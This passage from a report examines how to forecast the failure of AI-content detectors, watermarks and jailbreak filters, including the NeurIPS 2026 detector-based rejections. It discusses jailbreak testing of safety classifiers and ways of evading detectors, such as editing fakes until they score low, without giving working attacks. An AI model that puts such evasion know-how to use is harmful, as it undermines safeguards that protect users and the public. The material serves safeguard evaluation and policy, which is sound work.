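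Biswas calls this ability competence and measures it by the detector's AUROC on each generator. The outcome variable is calibration error, the average gap between the detector's scores and the true share of fakes. If a detector scores a set of images at 0.9 and only 60% are fake, the gap is 0.3. Biswas adjusted one detector's scores to be accurate on six familiar generators, then applied the same adjustment to all 21. The average error was 0.033 on generators where the AUROC was above 0.85 and 0.451 where it was below 0.60.

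Once Biswas accounted for competence, a generator's age had no significant independent effect. The individual results help explain why, because the detector's performance depended much more on what a generator did than on when it came out. The detector had trained on face swaps, and its AUROC averaged 0.91 on the six face-swapping programs and about 0.63 on the other 15. It had an AUROC of 0.943 on one face-swapping program from 2023 but only 0.470 on a lip-syncing program from 2019.

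Age could still have a moderate effect of its own that the study was unable to confirm. With only 21 generators, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.43 to be significant. After the correction for competence, the correlation between age and error fell from 0.30 to 0.01 for the detector's raw scores, which is good evidence against a separate effect, but it stayed at 0.36 for the adjusted scores.

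The correction may also remove the effect a forecaster cares about. If newer generators are harder to detect, they reduce the detector's competence, which then affects the error. Newer generators tended to have lower AUROCs in this study, but that correlation (−0.30) wasn't significant either. The outcome was calibration error, so the study doesn't directly show how a generator's age affects detection rates.

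Text detectors provide some further evidence that a generator's age is a poor guide to how well it can be detected. Tolstykh and colleagues plotted one detector's F1 score against the release dates of 29 generators and found that it rose by 0.109 a year, so newer models were easier to detect. They suspect this is because the detector's training data had few examples from the older, smaller models. Another of their detectors showed no significant trend.

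Measuring competence requires images that the tester knows to be real or fake. For a public generator, anyone can make some. For fakes from an unknown source, Biswas proposes looking at how undecided the detector's scores are. For a score p, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H of a detector's score is 1 when the score is 0.5, about 0.47 when it is 0.9, and 0 when the detector is certain. The tester averages H over a batch of images from one source, and a high average is a warning that the detector may fail on that source. For Biswas's main detector, this average separated the 14 generators with errors above 0.1 from the other seven almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99.

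The signal was less dependable on other detectors. The correlation between entropy and competence was −0.84 and −0.95 on two of them but only −0.38 on the third. Another signal, the distance between the new scores and the scores on familiar images, was even less consistent. A large distance meant high competence on one detector and low competence on another, so an alarm tuned on the first would have flagged the wrong generators on the second.

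Entropy also misses confident mistakes. If a detector gives every fake from a new generator a score of 0.01, the average entropy is as low as it would be if all the images were real. Someone could cause this deliberately by editing each fake until the detector gives it a very low score. The method also needs batches sorted by source. A social network receives images from many generators at once, so one new generator might hardly change the average.

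### Hours without a break

For jailbreak filters, the main evidence is how long people have tried to break them. Suppose testers spend n hours on a filter and find nothing. If breaks turn up at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95% confidence, therefore:

r ≤ 3/n

If testers attack a detector for n hours without breaking it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the break rate is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a break, roughly the length of the first test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the limit is 0.001 per hour, or one break per 1,000 hours. If the testers find one break, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

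One break per 1,000 hours is not much protection once the public has access. If 500 people spend ten hours each on the filter, they will find five breaks on average at that rate. The table gives the chance that they find at least one, with the true rate at its upper limit:

| Testing without a break | Upper limit on breaks per hour | Chance of a break in 5,000 public hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours | 0.001 | 99% |
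| 30,000 hours | 0.0001 | 39% |
| 300,000 hours | 0.00001 | 5% |

The true rate could be far below the limit, but the test can't show that. To be reasonably sure that a filter will survive a given number of hours, a company would need about 60 times as many hours of testing without a break. For 5,000 hours, that means about 300,000 hours of testing, which nobody is likely to pay for. Participants broke a later version of Anthropic's filters in a public test of about 3,700 hours. That result is consistent with the calculation, but it's only a loose check because the version was different.

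Some hours of testing are more likely to find a break than others, but the rule also counts them all equally. Experts know which tricks worked on similar filters, while a thousand beginners may all spend their first hour on the same few ideas from the internet. If an expert finds breaks ten times as fast as an average member of the public, a test of 3,000 public hours is equivalent to 300 expert hours, and the upper limit is one break per 100 expert hours. Four experts could together put in 100 hours within a week.

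The advantage of public testing is the variety of people who take part. Members of an expert team often share the same training and can overlook the same things, whereas a large crowd might include someone whose rare language or unusual hobby suggests a new approach. A company therefore can't use a fixed ratio to convert hours of public testing into hours of expert testing.

Hours are a poor measure of effort for automated attacks. People made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's latest filter in 1,736 hours. A program making ten attempts a second would match that number in five and a half hours, or in minutes with more computers. The number of attempts is also a poor measure, because many of the program's attempts would be slight variations on one another and would explore far fewer ideas than the same number of human attempts. Money is probably the best common unit for comparing human and automated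 attacks, provided the tester says what kind of attack it paid for.

The rate of breaks also changes over time, as attackers learn and share methods and the company updates the filter, so the hours of past testing may not reflect how the current filter performs. Ren and colleagues describe a related problem: a text detector "moves first". Its owner has to finalize it before release, while anyone who wants to evade it can keep editing a text until it passes. Tests before release therefore underestimate the risk if the testers could see fewer of the detector's verdicts than the public will.

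### Standing contests

A contest that ran every year under the same rules would give forecasters a series of comparable results. NIST, the US standards agency, has the beginnings of one in its *GenAI* programme. In the programme's 2026 text challenge, some teams build models that write like people, others write prompts for those models, and the rest build detectors. The prompts are meant to produce both accurate articles and misleading ones that readers would believe.

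NIST judges the results partly by AUROC and partly by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a detector's score and the truth (1 for AI text, 0 for human text). A detector that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. A detector that outputs 0.9 for AI text and 0.1 for human text has a Brier score of 0.01, and one that reverses those outputs has a Brier score of 0.81. A text generator succeeds if detectors have an AUROC of 0.5 or less and a Brier score of at least 0.25, while a detector succeeds if its AUROC is close to 1 and its Brier score is close to 0.

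These criteria leave a wide range of scores between success and failure. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8, for example, hasn't clearly succeeded, but the generator hasn't beaten it either. The criteria also omit the detection rate at a low false positive rate, which a university or journal would need to know. NIST could easily calculate it from the same scores.

NIST's challenge can't support a forecast yet. Its schedule had a trial run in September and October 2026 but no dates for the two main phases. A single round would also measure detectors at only one point in time. To learn how detectors age, NIST would have to keep each year's detectors and run them unchanged on later years' text. NIST could ask for detectors as self-contained software packages, which should be easy to store. Teams already have to submit their generators in this form. After three annual rounds, NIST would know how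 well detectors work when new, a year old and two years old. The results would still depend on who entered, and the strongest generators might be missing.

### Expert judgement

When there is almost no data on a question, such as whether an attacker will learn a watermark's secret key in the next two years, forecasters have to rely on expert judgement. A sensible procedure is to write the question with exact rules for resolving it, ask several experts separately for a probability, let them read one another's reasons and revise, and take the median. Scoring the forecasts once the outcome is known, for instance with the Brier score, shows whose judgement deserves more weight next time.

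Experts don't have a good record on this subject. The three dated deepfake predictions from 2019 were all too early, and prices on betting sites have depended as much on how people read the rules as on what they thought of detectors. But most of those predictions were single opinions given to reporters, so they are weak evidence about how well a careful procedure with several experts would work.

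Expert judgement probably works better when it starts from a count of past failures. At the 10% failure rate per release, the odds of a collapse are 1:9. If an unusual vocabulary were five times as common among models that break detectors as among models that don't, finding one in the next model would raise those odds to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. Nobody has measured that factor of five, so an expert would have to estimate it, but other people could see the estimate and replace it with their own.

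### Choosing a method

Forecasting loss of coverage requires repeated counts of marked content and some judgement about which companies will adopt or drop a watermark. None of the tests of detectors helps with this.

| Method | Drift | Adaptive attack | Loss of coverage | Checked against later outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test in release order | Good for the period between updates | Poor | No use | Only in hindsight, on generators that already existed |
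| Failures per release | Rough estimate | No use | No use | Only in hindsight, with two failures |
| Vocabulary distance | Promising for text | No use | No use | No, though it fits both past collapses |
| Entropy of scores | Promising for images | Poor, since it misses confident mistakes | No use | No |
| Rule of three | No use | Gives an upper limit for attackers like the testers | No use | Loosely, on a later version of Anthropic's filter |
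| Cost projection | No use | Good for a known attack on a fixed target | No use | Yes, for SHA-1, where it was about two years late |
| Standing contest | Good if organisers rerun old detectors | Good if strong attackers enter | No use | Not yet, in the case of NIST's text challenge |
| Expert judgement | Weak without a count to start from | Weak | Useful alongside counts of marked content | Yes, and the three dated deepfake forecasts were too early |

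## Setting review dates and replacing detectors

A journal needs a rule for when to test its detector and when to stop using it. Even a rough forecast of when the detector will fail can be enough to set that rule.

### Dates, events and thresholds

The simplest rule is to review the detector on a fixed date, such as every January. This works even if nobody follows AI news. But text detectors have failed suddenly when a new model came out. If a failure is equally likely on any day of the year, an annual review will find it six months late on average.

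A rule can also require a review after a particular event. Nakajima and Mizuno advise retesting a text detector whenever a language model is released. They also advise including text from older models in the test, because retrained detectors can stop recognising it. For a watermark or a jailbreak filter, the event might be a published attack. A company that opens its detector to the public should also retest it, because attackers can then query it.

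Some of these events are hard to observe. Companies announce new models, but attackers may keep their methods secret, and even researchers who want to report a weakness may struggle to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels, non-disclosure agreements that suppress findings, and companies with an incentive to play down reports. A company that waits for a published attack may therefore start its review long after someone found it.

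With a measured threshold, the owner stops relying on the detector when a test shows that it has expired. Because ordinary use doesn't reveal misses, someone has to keep generating new AI text to test the detector on. The threshold also has to allow for chance variation in test results. If a detector's true false positive rate is exactly 1%, a threshold of 18 flags per 1,000 human-written texts will be reached by chance in only 1% or 2% of tests.

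It makes sense to combine all three, using events and dates to determine when to test and the threshold to determine whether to keep using the detector. The most useful kind of date is an end date, after which a journal may not use the detector unless it has passed a recent test. If everyone forgets an end date, the journal stops acting on the detector's flags, whereas a detector with an ordinary review date would keep running. Switching off a jailbreak filter would leave the model unprotected, so in that case the company should restrict the model until someone has tested the filter.

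### When a retest pays for itself

Let h be the probability that a release breaks the detector, m the number of misses that an immediate test would avoid, c the cost of each miss and t the cost of the test. Testing at every release is worth it if:

h × m × c > t

Suppose a journal reviews its detector once a year and receives 30 papers a month written with a newly released model. If the release cuts the detection rate from 95% to 27%, the journal misses about 20 more of these papers every month. Testing on release day would reveal the problem six months earlier, on average, than the annual review. That avoids about 120 misses if the journal can switch to a better detector immediately. If each miss wastes $50 of reviewers' time, finding the failure early saves about $6,000.

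At the earlier estimate of a 10% risk per release, the test saves $600 on average. The table also shows the average saving at both ends of that estimate's confidence interval.

| Papers a month from the new model | If 1.2% of releases break the detector | If 10% do | If 31.7% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (small journal) | $7 | $60 | $190 |
| 30 (the journal above) | $72 | $600 | $1,902 |
| 300 (large publisher) | $720 | $6,000 | $19,020 |

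If a test costs $300, the large publisher should test at every release and the small journal shouldn't, whatever the true risk in that range. Only the middle journal needs a better forecast, because its decision depends on whether the risk is above 5%. Small journals in the same field could share a test. At a 10% risk, one $300 test would save 100 of them a total of $6,000.

A test for a sudden collapse in a detector's accuracy can be very small. Given 20 fresh AI texts, a detector that catches 95% of such texts will almost always flag at least 15, and one that catches 27% almost never will. Distinguishing 95% from 85% as reliably would take a few hundred texts.

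Testing is worth less if the vendor would fix the detector anyway. Pangram's detection of GPT-5.4 improved a lot after about two months. If the journal could count on a similar fix, an early test would avoid only about 40 misses, and the risk would have to exceed 15% for the test to be worthwhile. For jailbreak filters, a single miss could do so much harm that testing is worthwhile under the formula at almost any price, but testers can easily overlook the one attack that works.

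### The NeurIPS rejections

In 2026, the position paper track at NeurIPS had a clear policy on AI writing but no announced date for retesting its detector. The track, which publishes arguments more than experiments, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. They could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and had to declare any use (NeurIPS, 2026).

The organisers used Pangram 3.3.2 to check compliance. It splits a paper into passages and flags each one with an estimated probability above 75% of containing AI text. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With the default passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 0.9. The organisers worried that a few AI sentences could make Pangram flag a long passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. With the same papers and detector, 12.7% of papers then scored at least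 0.9.

They then applied these rules:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 0.8 | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 0.5 | The authors had declared no AI use, or hadn't made a declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence by 15 June |

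The first three groups make up the 178 rejections, which authors could not normally appeal. Authors in the last group had to provide an online version history showing the paper before AI edits, after AI edits, and as submitted. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

These thresholds were probably strict enough to make false accusations rare. The organisers tested 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, from FAccT, a conference on the social effects of algorithms, and none scored 0.5 or more. However, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, and the published figures for these papers use the longer passages. The organisers' other tests were small. One compared passage lengths using ten AI-written papers, three of which scored below 0.9 with the shorter passages.

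A second flagged paper by the same person adds little evidence, since if Pangram misclassifies one paper because of their writing style, it may well misclassify the other. The rule about declarations is harder to defend, because someone who used no AI, truthfully said so and wrongly got a score of 0.6 would be rejected without a normal appeal. The rule would not apply to someone with the same score who declared using AI.

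The detector's age then became a problem for anyone who wanted to copy the procedure. In August, two months after the appeals deadline, Meta released Muse-Glimmer, the model whose rewrites this version of Pangram mostly missed in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests. This doesn't cast doubt on the June rejections, but a conference that adopted the NeurIPS settings that September could have missed most papers written with Muse-Glimmer, and nothing in the published rules would have prompted it to retest the detector. Pangram has since replaced that version, and a score of 0.9 from the new one may not mean the same thing, so the organisers would have to test their thresholds again before using them in 2027.

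*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, notes that the call for papers at least made the policy clear.

### What current rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI output detectable. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The law firm Cobalt notes that companies don't have to mark content that entered circulation before August, so some of it will stay unmarked.

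The European Commission (2026) counted 266 organisations that had signed the accompanying Code of Practice by 18 November, including 103 that had signed the section on marking. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the Commission, companies that haven't signed can comply in other ways but must show national authorities that their methods are adequate.

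For most images, audio and video, the Code requires both a watermark and a signed record attached to the file. Companies must test their marking and detection before release "and regularly thereafter", but the European Commission's text gives no interval. It also calls for low error rates without setting a numerical limit, so an inspector couldn't use it to decide that a detector needed replacing.

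The Code has better rules for retiring a detector. A company may retire one only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises content the company marked earlier. A company that closes down without offering a replacement must give the detector to the authorities. These rules suit watermarks, which stay in circulation for years. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which oversees the Code, will review the Code at least every two years. That would be far too slow for a text classifier, since 22 models could appear in that time at the recent pace, but it matters less for watermarks.

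To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model must have safeguards that stop any known or easily found combination of the listed jailbreak techniques from reliably producing practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues built the standard from defences that other companies already use, so a developer can't easily argue that it is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could make it a condition for buying AI. For now it remains a proposal, and version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI plans to test new models as companies release them, which would identify those that are badly protected. Testing only at release could miss new attacks on older models.

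Disputes can arise when nobody has agreed how serious an attack must be to trigger action. In June 2026, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic after a report of a possible jailbreak. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic objected to recalling a widely used model over a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said that such a standard would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its objection was reasonable. AISI's testers had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, so a rule requiring a recall after any jailbreak would apply to nearly every model.

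According to its account of the episode, Anthropic added safeguards, redeployed Claude Fable 5 and called for a shared way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. It then published for comment a draft framework that distinguishes jailbreaks that unblock minor bad behaviour from those that unblock a wide range of harmful answers. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

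A severity rating can make an event trigger much more sensible, since a company could log a minor jailbreak and restrict the model only after a serious one. Who assigns the rating will matter a great deal, because companies have an incentive to play findings down. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it required retesting.

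| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Retest interval | End date for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 and its Code | Law in force, Code voluntary | "Regularly", with no number | None |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Proposal, version 1.0 | None fixed, but FAR.AI plans to test new models | None |
| Jailbreak severity ratings | Proposals from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum | Not their purpose, since they grade attacks | Not their purpose |

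*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, reports that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Without such a standard, a company that retested its safeguards at fixed intervals would still not know what counts as passing.

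### Retraining or replacing

Some people would keep retraining detectors and accept the gaps. Retraining has so far restored most of the accuracy of text detectors, and the best jailbreak filters have become much harder to break. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was pessimistic about defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Detectors also work without the cooperation of whoever made the material. When a story that won a Commonwealth Foundation prize looked AI-written, people could run it through Pangram without asking the author for drafts. Pangram labelled it entirely AI-generated.

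Others would rely more on measures that don't require a program to recognise AI content. Eric Mitchell, who helped create DetectGPT and later joined OpenAI, told a Hoover Institution seminar that "evasion might just be easier than detection". He said it is far easier to trace a text to a particular model by monitoring that model where people use it. A company could log its model's answers and search the log later. But logs raise privacy problems, cover only that company's models and may not match a text that someone has reworded.

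Signed provenance records are the most developed alternative. When a program creates or edits a picture, it records what it did, calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. New AI models don't weaken the signature, so these records avoid drift.

They have other weaknesses:

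- **Removal.** Anyone can strip the record from a file, and many honest pictures never had one, so a missing record proves almost nothing. The Code tells companies to preserve records but accepts that they can't guarantee what others do.
- **Plain text.** Text that someone pastes into an email or a web form can't carry such a record. The Code therefore requires only a watermark for it.
- **Stolen keys.** A program that runs on the user's own computer may have no safe place to keep the signing key. Someone who extracts it could sign false records.
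- **False scenes.** The signature protects the record, not the truth of the picture. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

Identity checks can make abuse harder. A company could require identification before giving access to advanced biology help, and a banned user would then need another person's identity to return. But the check only establishes who opened the account, which could later be shared, sold or stolen. Strict checks would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. And identity checks can't control an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

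The better choice depends largely on whether the person checking can demand evidence. A conference can ask for drafts because authors want it to publish their papers, but a social network can't ask a stranger to prove where a video came from before it spreads. NeurIPS expects version histories to become standard, although a determined cheat could fake one by having AI write the early drafts too.

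NeurIPS used its detector to choose which authors had to provide a history. This saves work, but authors whose AI text the detector misses never have to show anything. The organisers could fix this by also asking a random sample of the authors who passed. In 2026, 668 papers passed. If the organisers had checked 60 of them and found six whose authors couldn't show that they had followed the policy, they could have estimated that about 10% of those that passed had a problem. The estimate would be rough, because some honest authors would have lost their drafts and some cheats would have faked them. But it would measure misses among real submissions, and the organisers could compare it with a threshold every year.
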